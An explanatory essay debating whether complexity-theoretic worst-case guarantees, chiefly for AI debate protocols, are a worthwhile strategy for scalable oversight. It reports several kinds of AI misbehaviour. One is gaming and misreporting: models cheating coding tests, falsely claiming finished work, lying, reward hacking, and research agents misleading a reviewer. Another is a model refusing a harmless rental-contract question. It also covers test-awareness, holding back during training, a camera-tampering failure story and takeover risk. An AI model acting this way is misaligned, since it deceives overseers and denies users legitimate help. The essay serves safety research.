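# Whether worst-case complexity guarantees are a useful research strategy for scalable oversight

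## What scalable oversight and complexity guarantees are

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to evaluate unaided. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues emphasized systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Both definitions appear in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production.

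Scalable oversight is still mostly a research subject, and part of that research is mathematical. Some theorists at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities write down rules for training and judging AI systems, then try to prove that under those rules an honest system beats a dishonest one, however capable the dishonest one is. They use tools from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Critics reply that one can learn little about trained neural networks and the people who rate their answers from theorems about idealised machines.

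### Why people cannot reward what they cannot check

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model produces an answer, a person (or a model standing in for a person) scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This pushes the model towards whatever the scorer approves of, which is fine as long as the scorer can tell good work from bad. When the scorer can't, training still favours the answers the scorer approves of, whether or not they are good.

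Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how this affects AI-written research. Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Current models already misbehave when they cannot complete a task. Their developers report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about harder work, where the reviewer has no test to run.

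Sometimes people could check an AI system's work but cannot afford to. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying an expert to read a whole contract closely to produce one training example is too expensive.

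*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out that researchers use "scalable oversight" both for a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and for a check that catches false answers when the model is in use. The theorems mostly concern training.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The rules for who says what, in which order, and how the judge decides make up the debate's protocol. The method relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this is true in any particular setting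 as an empirical question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this might save the judge work. One system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer attacks one step of the trace, and after a few exchanges they are arguing about which version of a software library the company runs. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

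### Finding an answer and checking one

The mathematics starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, one way to find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 is the obvious method of trying to divide it by each prime in order. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, works because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Checking this answer takes a single multiplication.

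The difference hardly matters for a four-digit number, but complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. Here n is the number of digits. Trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number, up to its square root, can take about ten to the power n/2 divisions, so every two extra digits multiply the work by ten. This growth is exponential, meaning that adding a fixed amount to the size multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Checking the factors by schoolbook multiplication takes about (n/2)² single-digit multiplications if each factor has about n/2 digits, so doubling the digits quadruples the work. Growth like this, no faster than a fixed power of the size, is called polynomial.

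| Digits in the number | Divisions needed to find a factor by trial, at most | Single-digit multiplications needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 2,500 |
| 260 | 10¹³⁰ | 16,900 |

Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor than trial division, but on ordinary computers the running time of every known method still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. Nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist.

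The last row of the table has a real counterpart in RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a set of challenge problems that people use to gauge the security of RSA encryption. The previous record, RSA-250, took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines and a few months, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). An engineer named Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). How he did it was less clear, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* asked whether he had really used only "good old paper and pencil". But people can verify the result without knowing his method. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives both factors, and anyone with a computer can multiply them and compare the product with RSA-260. This check doesn't depend on Lu's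 honesty, which is why theorists of oversight find this kind of problem attractive.

Cook also estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number, the minimum size now recommended for RSA keys, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Checking the factors by schoolbook multiplication would take about six times as much effort as checking those of RSA-260.

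P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues compare these classes to ways of training a model. A person who can demonstrate a task can train a model by example (P), and a person who can only recognise good work can train it by reward (NP). Debate is meant for work that a person could not judge even after seeing it explained. Their 2018 theorem shows that in an idealised version of debate, a limited judge can settle questions that theorists believe are far beyond NP.

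### The vocabulary of guarantees

Theorists write growth rates in big-O notation. A procedure takes O(n²) steps on a problem of size n if there is some constant c such that it takes at most c × n² steps for every n above some threshold. For example, a procedure that takes 3n² + 50n steps is O(n²) because it takes at most 4n² steps once n reaches 50. A procedure that takes a billion times n² steps is also O(n²). O(1) means that the number of steps stays below a fixed limit however large the problem gets. These statements are asymptotic bounds, which describe how resource use or error grows with problem size and leave out constant factors.

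A guarantee also has to specify which inputs it covers. An average-case guarantee is a proven claim that holds on most inputs drawn from a given distribution. For example, testing a number for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 takes moments, and it finds a factor for about 11 in every 15 large numbers picked at random. A worst-case guarantee is a proven claim that holds for every input and, where there is an opponent, for every strategy the opponent might use. The divisibility test has no such guarantee, because it finds no factor of RSA-260, which its makers chose to be hard to factor. Research on debate includes both kinds of guarantee. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if it leads to correct answers on almost all questions from a distribution. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), proves a result for each individual question.

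A debate theorem guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater can successfully defend a true claim. Soundness means that an honest opponent will catch a false claim with high probability. A protocol needs both because a judge could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or completeness alone by accepting every claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely in their 2023 paper. Debater A argues for "yes" and debater B for "no". The protocol has completeness c if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least c against every possible B. It has soundness s if, whenever the true answer is no, every possible A wins with probability at most s against an honest B. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. The gap can be modest because the judge can repeat the debate and go with the majority.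 If the honest side wins each debate with probability two thirds, the majority of 101 independent debates is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

That definition also requires the honest debater to win with limited computation, while the dishonest one may compute without limit. This turns the 2018 slogan about lying and refuting into a claim that a theorist can prove or disprove for a given protocol.

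### Human judgement as an oracle

Unlike factoring, the question of whether a contract is fair or an experiment is sound has no mathematical definition, and no theorist can write down the function that a human judge computes. Theorists therefore usually treat human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step and whose inner workings the protocol cannot use. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a set of instructions in ordinary language serves as a program, which consults the oracle whenever a step calls for judgement. The oracle can also represent other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings.

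Modelling human judgement as an oracle lets theorists prove results without a theory of how people think, and measure human labour by counting questions to the oracle. During training, the debaters mostly predict what a person would say from what they have already learned about human judgement, so only the judge's questions take up people's time. The model also defines a correct answer as the one the instructions would yield if people carefully judged every step. Any mistake people would make in judging a step therefore carries over to the theorem, and the systematic errors of real judges are a standing objection to the model.

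The oracle also limits which theorems apply. Some of the best-known theorems in the field show how a weak checker can verify the work of a single, much more powerful machine that it does not trust. They rely on a precise definition of the task, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main ones become false when the computation includes an oracle. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two powerful machines compete, which is a large part of why theorists work on debate.

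### What a guarantee says, and what people dispute

Guarantees about oversight have the general form "if the judge satisfies condition A, the debaters satisfy condition B and the training satisfies condition C, then the honest strategy wins."

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the conditions and conclusion such a guarantee might have. The human input used to judge debates must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. The debaters must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many parts that neither side can find the flaw. Training must bring the models close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. This could fail if a model held back certain moves so that training never reinforced them. If all the conditions hold,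 the trained system gives wrong answers on at most a small, known fraction of questions.

AISI researchers call this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a process meets a specification if given enough resources. The term is easy to confuse with "asymptotic bound", which only describes how a quantity grows. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

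One question in the dispute over this research is whether actual judges, models and training runs meet the theorems' conditions closely enough for the conclusions to follow. Proofs alone cannot answer it. Irving and colleagues called their own complexity arguments "analogies only".

The other question is whether looking for such theorems is a good use of research effort even if no real system satisfies them. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, AISI asks the field to work out when oversight methods have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be. An impossibility proof could save researchers from building a protocol that could never work, even if the model behind the proof was crude. But even a theorem that holds in practice might have been a poor use of effort if a few months of experiments would have taught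 researchers the same thing.

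## The case for starting from theory

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, thinks looking for such theorems is worth a great deal of effort. He has worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI. In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that bets heavily on theory. Much of the argument he gave 80,000 Hours that year rests on what nobody can yet observe. Paul Christiano, his co-author on the debate paper, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have given different reasons, about how to do research well.

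### Systems that do not exist yet

Everything developers know about training comes from models that people can still mostly supervise. Irving expects a sharp change once models pass human ability, because people will no longer understand the models' work well enough to know which behaviour they are rewarding. If he is right, a method that passes every test before the change could still fail after it.

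Some of Irving's distrust comes from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind language model that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team trained it on poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a more capable model wouldn't make this kind of mistake. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability, but said that Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, had just refused to help him with his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. These two anecdotes show only that good behaviour in one domain doesn't always carry over to another, and neither involves a model beyond human supervision.

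Reed also objected that developers train superhuman Go programs without anything going badly wrong. Irving answered that this depends on the opponent. If a program trains against a weak opponent of fixed strength, many bad moves win, and training reinforces whatever wins. The program learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to strong players. Irving, a former 1-dan amateur, says his own play gets worse in the same way if he plays too many weak opponents.

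In scalable oversight, the judge takes the place of the weak opponent. A model trained long enough against a judge of fixed ability gets better at winning the judge's approval, but past some point it may get worse at the actual task. The Go developers can at least find a stronger player to test their program against, but nobody can do this for a model that is better than every available judge.

Irving therefore wants researchers to "buy the future", meaning to get some information now that would otherwise arrive only with superhuman systems. He describes three ways to do this. AI companies mainly experiment on their most capable models, which are the closest anyone can get to future systems but still come before the change he expects.

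Researchers can also design a scaled-down experiment in which an obstacle they expect from superhuman systems already appears. In one that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, people who had seen a physics problem argued about the answer before a judge who had not, so the judge was at a disadvantage even though everyone involved was human.

The remaining way is theory, which can study situations that no experiment can yet produce. A theorist writes a mathematical model of a superhuman system, for example one with a large stock of heuristics (shortcuts that give answers without explicit reasoning), and asks whether a given protocol would reward it for honesty. According to Irving, current AI models lose accuracy after a few rounds of argument, while people can debate for hours. A theorist can ask who would win a hundred-round debate even though no AI model can take part in one yet.

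Theorists may be able to model a system that nobody has built. Irving, whose doctorate was in computational physics, points out that physicists have good theories of steel beams that do not mention atoms. He hopes that a theory of fast systems with many heuristics could similarly leave out the details of any particular neural network.

A critic can deny that there is a sharp change at human level. According to Irving, Dario Amodei, a co-author of the debate paper who now heads Anthropic, disagreed with him about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. On that view, each generation of models provides evidence about the next. A critic could also accept the sharp change but doubt that a theorist's model resembles the superhuman system any more closely than an experiment does. Both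 are extrapolations, and Barnes's experiments revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments before theorists had a model of it.

### Failures that allow no second try

Reed raised an objection to the Go example. If weak supervision produces bad players, it should hold back capabilities as well as alignment, and then dangerous systems might never arrive. Irving replied that developers can recover from a failure of capabilities but perhaps not from a failure of alignment.

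He gave the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example. As he tells it, the developers had a version that seemed superhuman when it played against itself and its predecessors, but then a human player beat it easily. The developers changed something and ended up with a program that beat people. A model that lacks some ability is of little use, so its developers eventually notice the problem and fix it.

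Irving then imagines that developers of superhuman models get their oversight method wrong 20% of the time, for capabilities and alignment alike. When the mistake affects capabilities, they get a weak model and lose a generation. When it affects alignment, the model takes over the world. He offers the 20% only as an illustration, but such a risk adds up quickly. If each generation carries an independent 20% chance of an alignment failure, the chance of avoiding one is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, over five generations and about 11% over ten.

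If trial and error is this dangerous, developers need reasons to trust a method before they use it on a superhuman system. Irving thinks theory can supply some of those reasons.

This argument requires that serious alignment failures come without smaller, survivable ones that developers could learn from. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI takes the opposite view, that raising capabilities gradually while strengthening safeguards helps reveal problems early and shows what works in practice. Irving concedes that current models provide some evidence, so developers have more than one try, but he finds that evidence discouraging. Companies have worked hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, and the models they release still do it.

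The asymmetry is a reason to be careful, but someone who accepts it might instead conclude that we should build superhuman systems more slowly, which Irving also favours. Whether theorems can provide the missing knowledge is a separate question.

### Between experiments and full verification

The most ambitious use of theory would be formal verification, a machine-checkable proof that a program meets its specification on every input. In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that it thinks full verification may be too hard to achieve, and that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety. The team hopes to aim for something in between, an asymptotic guarantee that a model will be honest given enough resources, including good human data, training time and network capacity. Experimenters would look for evidence that real training approaches this ideal.

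Resolution's founders, several of whom came from that team, set a similar limit on what they try to prove. They want to prove theorems under assumptions about training, not guarantees for neural networks, and then move actual training closer to those assumptions.

Irving has written that most later studies of scalable oversight lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments. If so, it means little that they didn't find any. He concluded that the field needs better datasets and more experiments with human participants, so he does not treat this weakness in the experiments as a point in favour of theory alone.

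The AISI team acknowledges that obfuscated arguments are still an obstacle, and that even if a guarantee allows only a few errors, a capable model might be able to place them where they do the most harm.

If experiments on current models can't show that a superhuman system is safe, it isn't obvious how they could show that its training meets the conditions of a theorem. The middle position works only if those conditions are easier to test than safety itself. This seems plausible in Christiano's example, where a safety argument might require that models can do a certain task easily enough, such as predicting some aspect of human preferences. If present models can do it, later ones probably can too. A condition such as "the model never holds back during training" looks much harder to test in advance.

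### Assuming the worst as a way of working

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He looks for training methods that can compete with ordinary ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. He proposes a method, tries to think of such a story, and repairs or abandons the method if he finds one.

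In one method Christiano considers, an AI system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any course of action. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for the plan whose video they would rate highest. In his failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't see and using it to tamper with the cameras. Faked footage can look better than any real outcome, so the system chooses a plan that produces it.

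Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, which is enough for him to reject the method. He then considers giving the raters AI assistants, as in debate. He also has a failure story for this whole family of methods, in which the system learns things during training that no assistant can break down and explain.

The approach saves work because it is often easier to find one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. A single counterexample similarly saves a mathematician from trying to prove a false conjecture. The failure case can be simple or extreme, because the method is supposed to work in those cases too. Christiano also expects the results to depend less on guesses about what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive, since the method will already have held up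 against a wide range of imagined failures.

Some stories fail Christiano's test. He dropped one in which an AI system predicts human behaviour by simulating the world atom by atom, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the same difficulty arose when he supposed only that the system thinks in terms unfamiliar to people.

He put the chance of finding a method that survives all such stories at 25–50%. Even then, he did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought applied work would eventually outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. He therefore recommended doing theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

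*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by Shlegeris, separates several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that a real adversary is present. Suppose a misaligned AI system proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps. The system will probably find a harmful action that they miss. It doesn't help much that harmful actions are rare among all possible actions, because the system is looking for them.

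The training algorithm, by contrast, is stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters that each improve the score a little. It may produce a misaligned model, but it does not optimize for misalignment. If half of the models it might find were aligned, Shlegeris reasons, the developers would have about an even chance of getting an aligned one. It therefore matters how common dangerous models are, not just whether they exist. He wrote the post after noticing that he had been confusing these two situations himself.

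Shlegeris also argues that pessimistic assumptions give more general results. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a scheme that is secure under this assumption also works in every easier case. He thinks alignment researchers can make pessimistic assumptions for the same reason.

He also considers where effort makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of a good outcome, p, follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. A little extra progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large when p is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks things will probably go well should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and someone who expects disaster should work on scenarios that are better than expected.

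These reasons call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If an adversary is present, the reply is that it will seek out far-fetched actions. A researcher who wants generality can admit that the scenario is unlikely and say that a solution to it would also cover the likely cases. A dishonest debater rewarded in training for winning looks like an adversary, which is the best reason for a debate theorem to cover every strategy the debater might use. But how often training produces such a debater is an empirical question.

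Commenters on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* disagreed about whether the worst case is easier to work with. One pointed out that theorists often prove worst-case bounds long before they can prove anything about average cases. Another replied that worst-case guarantees are usually impossible in machine learning. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method predicts unseen data better than any other when averaged over every pattern the data could follow. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the world, and this commenter expected many assumptions drawn from current systems to hold up to human-level AI. A third view was that some worst-case goals remain sensible even in machine learning. For example, a learning algorithm can be guaranteed to do nearly as well over time as the best of a given set of strategies, even though good predictions can't be guaranteed.

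The commenters were partly talking about different tasks, finding the best method and finding an acceptable one. Finding the method with the best worst case can be easier than finding the one with the best average, because each method is judged on only one case. But that method may still be unacceptable. Any method that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, so a worst-case standard is never easier to meet than an average-case one. Christiano's programme depends on the premise that some affordable training method meets the worst-case standard, and he names feasibility as one of his biggest concerns.

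### What a failed search might yield

Christiano thinks the search would be useful even if it failed. If no method survives, he expects to find simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable, and perhaps to learn what causes it. He compares this with P versus NP, which theorists have not solved, though they have learned a good deal about why it is hard to solve.

Irving makes the same comparison and names the three known barriers: relativisation, natural proofs and algebrisation. Each rules out a family of proof techniques, though the natural proofs barrier depends on a standard assumption from cryptography. Relativisation, the oldest, comes from Baker, Gill and Solovay, who showed in 1975 that P and NP are equal if every computer can consult a certain oracle, and different if every computer can consult a certain other one. A proof that would still work after adding any oracle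 therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, and theorists know not to attempt such proofs.

Irving hopes that obstacles in alignment could be equally useful. If a theorem showed why a class of oversight methods fails, researchers would know what a new method has to get around. Developers might learn that a method needs more data or more care than they had planned. The theorem could also strengthen the case for slowing down. Resolution's founders give this as a reason for staying outside the AI companies, since they can be louder from outside if they find only obstacles.

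This assumes that an obstacle in the theorist's model is also an obstacle in practice. P versus NP is a mathematical question, so a mathematical barrier applies to it directly. An oversight protocol that fails for some conceivable question and opponent might still work on the questions people ask and the models companies train. A developer who believed this would have no reason to change plans because of the theorem.

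### Whether theory is neglected

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory. He thinks this is because experiments have driven progress in machine learning for decades, and researchers at the companies see them succeed every day. He also thinks the companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want it, but still don't do it. Resolution's founders also believe that most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

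Alignment is at most about 25 years old as a field, and few people worked on it for most of that time, so Irving infers that easy results may remain. He thinks the missing pieces may be good definitions more than deep mathematics, in which case strong theorists from other fields could make progress in six months or a year. He cares about speed because he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, which would be too soon for theory that takes decades to build.

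His claim about the companies needs some qualification. He worked on debate at OpenAI, and theorists at Google DeepMind have helped prove several of the main theorems about it. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created and whose subjects include computational complexity theory. When OpenAI announced the grant, it said that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, which could explain why it pays outsiders to do some of the work.

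Funding from outside the companies has grown quickly. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the Alignment Project's total at £27 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a much larger sum, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Both sums also pay for experiments, so they overstate the spending on theory. Still, the argument that theory is neglected weakens as this money is spent, and Resolution acknowledges that academics and small nonprofits already do a lot of relevant theory.

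A critic could accept that the companies do little theory but deny that this makes it a good opportunity, since the companies may have considered theory and judged experiments more productive. Irving admits that they might be right, and wants the field to pursue both. The record so far gives the critic some support. Resolution's founders write that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

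## The case against relying on complexity results

Researchers at Anthropic have given the fullest statement of the opposite strategy, which is to train models, look for bad behaviour and try to remove it. They think that people who choose problems in advance will often choose the wrong ones, though they do not claim that theory is useless. Other critics doubt that a proof can establish much about a real system, or object that theory takes time from more urgent work.

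### Finding problems by building and testing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that it is hard to make rapid progress "without close contact with our object of study". There are so many possible AI systems, safety failures and remedies that someone who only thinks about them can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic left room for theory, but expected experiments to matter more and to improve the theory. It also listed debate among the methods that work only on large models, so it thought that studying smaller models could not show whether debate works.

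Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described a case of this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). People had long worried that reinforcement learning (training by reward) would turn language models into agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people. Some early models that were heavily trained this way seemed to confirm the worry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about the problem, which he now says "didn't age well".

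Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. One model puts the target model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, while another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) behaved better still. The remedies were simple. To stop models from doing harm when they act as agents, Leike's colleagues added some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and the rate of harm fell to almost zero. They also found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was in a test. After they removed the dataset, the model noticed tests less often and behaved better.

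They would not have found that dataset through a theorem. The worry came from theory and at first looked justified, and then ordinary engineering dealt with the cases people could see. But Leike calls the audits "very imperfect", and says alignment is still on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Debate theorists care most about hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and Leike reports little progress on these, although his team's scalable oversight research concentrated on them for much of 2025.

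Leike hopes to get round the problem by arguing that people need not align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could still read that model's work. The empiricist case therefore depends a good deal on whether AI systems can do alignment research.

### What automated researchers have achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that AI agents can mitigate at least some alignment failures. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a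 small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

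Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's mark and a perfect mark. Raising a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, for example, closes half the gap. They took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's marks in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

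Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

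In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Leike's plan depends on weaker models helping to align stronger ones in this way.

Chen and colleagues qualify the comparison with people. The researchers submitted their ideas once and could not improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Monitoring also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement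 learning.

They also chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and contrast these with hard-to-supervise work such as scalable oversight. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes closer to the oversight problem. Its AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a way to scale up research on scalable oversight. But someone has to know the right answers to score such an experiment, so it can only show which methods work when the experimenter can check the strong model's answers, even if the weak supervisor can't.

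### When nobody knows the right answer

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI reply that alignment research lacks safe ways to learn from its mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, but this did little harm before the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to give up the idea. By contrast, developers who release a dangerous model by mistake may get no second try, as Irving also argues.

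Even if every experiment is sound, researchers could combine the results incorrectly and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that all ten share a blind spot, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be a bigger problem when AI agents do the research, because the agents share weights and training data. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. This helps with chance errors but not with an error that every copy of the model makes.

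However, this is also a problem for debate. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, write that existing oversight protocols may not work because they have no good way of combining correlated evidence. Their argument shows that experiments may not be enough, but it doesn't establish whether theorems can provide what is missing.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by an Anthropic researcher, accepts much of this and still recommends experiments. It agrees that people overseeing a system smarter than themselves have no reliable source of correct answers, and that current models have not yet posed this difficulty. The researcher is still most worried about training models on long real-world tasks such as running a business, which rewards them for acquiring resources and power. In early 2024 the researcher put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%.

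One proposed remedy is to study model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Because the researchers know the flaw is there, they can check whether a method finds or removes it. Another remedy is interpretability, which examines a model's internal computations and might detect bad intentions behind good behaviour. The essay's nine research directions include scalable oversight but not proofs.

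This is a better answer to Irving than results on current models, because it does not depend on future models going wrong in the same ways. It still requires assuming that a flaw planted by researchers resembles one that would arise by itself in a more capable model. Theorists make a similar assumption about their mathematical models.

### The bridge and the proof

A proof covers a mathematical object, and a critic can argue that the danger lies in how the real system differs from it. Suppose an engineer assumes that no force on a bridge will exceed some value K and proves that the bridge will stand. The bridge then collapses because of resonance, in which small forces arrive in time with its natural swing and their effects add up. The engineer had considered wind and traffic when choosing K, but not their timing.

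A defender of theory can answer that a better proof would have covered this. If a theorem holds for every pattern of forces below K, it holds for rhythmic ones too, even if the engineer has never heard of resonance. The simplest model of a swinging bridge already includes it:

m x″ + c x′ + k x = F(t)

Here x is how far the bridge has moved, m is its mass, c its damping, k its stiffness and F(t) the force at time t. A steady force K moves the bridge by K/k. A force that swings between K and −K at the natural frequency eventually moves it by K/(2ζk), where ζ, the damping ratio, measures how quickly the swinging dies away. If ζ is 0.01, the swinging force moves the bridge 50 times as far as the steady one.

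The critic and the defender have different proofs in mind. A proof that treats the force as steady is valid but doesn't protect the bridge. A proof that covers every pattern of force does protect it, but the engineer must make the bridge at least 50 times as stiff to keep the movement within the same limit. To avoid that extra stiffness, the engineer has to assume something about which rhythms occur, and someone has to check that assumption at the site.

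Debate theorems are more like the second proof. They cover every strategy the game allows a dishonest debater, including ones no theorist has thought of, but not effects that the model of the game leaves out. For example, when theorists treat the judge as an oracle, its answer depends only on the question it receives, so the model leaves out the possibility that a long series of individually harmless statements could wear the judge down, as it might well do to a person.

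The critic also dislikes the assumptions that theory requires. An informal argument can start from the premise that a person who thinks for a day will do no harm, which is vague but probably true. A theorem about neural networks needs premises about networks and functions, which the critic expects to be false more often. The defender would represent the person's day of thought as an unknown function, then assume that the function is safe and that a network can learn it. The human-judgement oracle is a similar device, and it gives no reason to believe that a network will learn to predict human judgement.

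The critic objects to guarantees, not to all theory, and thinks that in practice engineers get much of their confidence in safety from tests. The defender replies that engineers who test a Mars lander on Earth need theory to know what the tests imply about Mars, and that theory matters more when the stakes are high and the project is unusual. The critic agrees that people must extrapolate but denies that they need theorems to do it, since programmers routinely write working code for new problems without proving it correct. The defender is right that test results need interpretation, but it doesn't follow that the interpretation has to rest on a worst-case guarantee.

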